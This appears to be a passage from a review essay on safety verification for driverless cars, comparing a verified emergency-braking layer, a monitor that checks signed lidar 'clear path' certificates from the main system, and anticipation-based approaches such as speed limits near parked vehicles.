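ISO 26262 lets designers divide a safety requirement between two sufficiently independent elements, and one permitted division puts a full level D requirement on one element and no integrity level on the other. In principle, a verified braking layer could take the whole requirement not to hit a stationary obstacle ahead, but not the requirement to give way at a junction, which it cannot meet alone.

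Bansal and colleagues also rely on accident records. They reviewed four fatal collisions with public investigation reports, and in each the automated system had missed an obstacle or lost track of it. This shows that such failures kill people, but it is weak evidence that they will cause most deaths involving driverless cars, because there were only four cases and in some of them the car only had a driver-assistance system.

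Jackson and colleagues support a small verified core but doubt that an ordinary braking layer can provide it. They want a monitor that can be verified, avoids needless interventions, and prevents collisions in a wide range of conditions. In their view, a monitor with its own simple perception cannot meet all three requirements. For example, a monitor that brakes when 10 per cent of lidar points come from nearby will miss a motorcycle that covers less than that, and may still brake for snow. A filter to remove the snow may be too complex to verify. They consider AEB useful but not sufficient because it may brake too late.

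Their alternative requires the main system to prove that the road is clear. The main system selects lidar points from beams that passed between the snowflakes and reached the road or objects beyond, and sends them to the monitor as a certificate. Each point is direct evidence of a clear line from the sensor, and the sensor signs its readings so that the main system cannot invent them. The monitor only has to check that the points cover the path densely enough to rule out an obstacle above a certain size. This is simpler to verify than a snow filter, but a sensor fault can still affect both the main system and the monitor. The certificate also shows only that the path is clear now, so it cannot rule out that a person is about to step into it.

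On the opposing view, speed choice and anticipation determine most of the risk before an emergency brake acts. Waymo's benchmark reflects this view by including how a competent driver stays out of conflicts. The evidence comes from models of human driving, whole-vehicle tests and crash rates, and the hidden-pedestrian calculation also supports this view. Whole-vehicle crash rates include collisions at junctions and from behind, but they take a long time to collect and apply to software that the company may since have changed. Good anticipation also depends on predictions from learned models, which nobody can verify.

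A verified layer can enforce some of this caution itself by applying the speed limit that Bansal and colleagues derive from the guaranteed detection range and the car's braking. With a parked van 10 m ahead, the car would have to slow to about 32 km/h to be able to stop for someone who steps out from behind it. The layer could impose that limit beside every parked vehicle, which would slow the car considerably, or only where a learned model predicts that people will appear. The second choice would make the speed limit depend on an unverified prediction, even though the braking rule remained verified.
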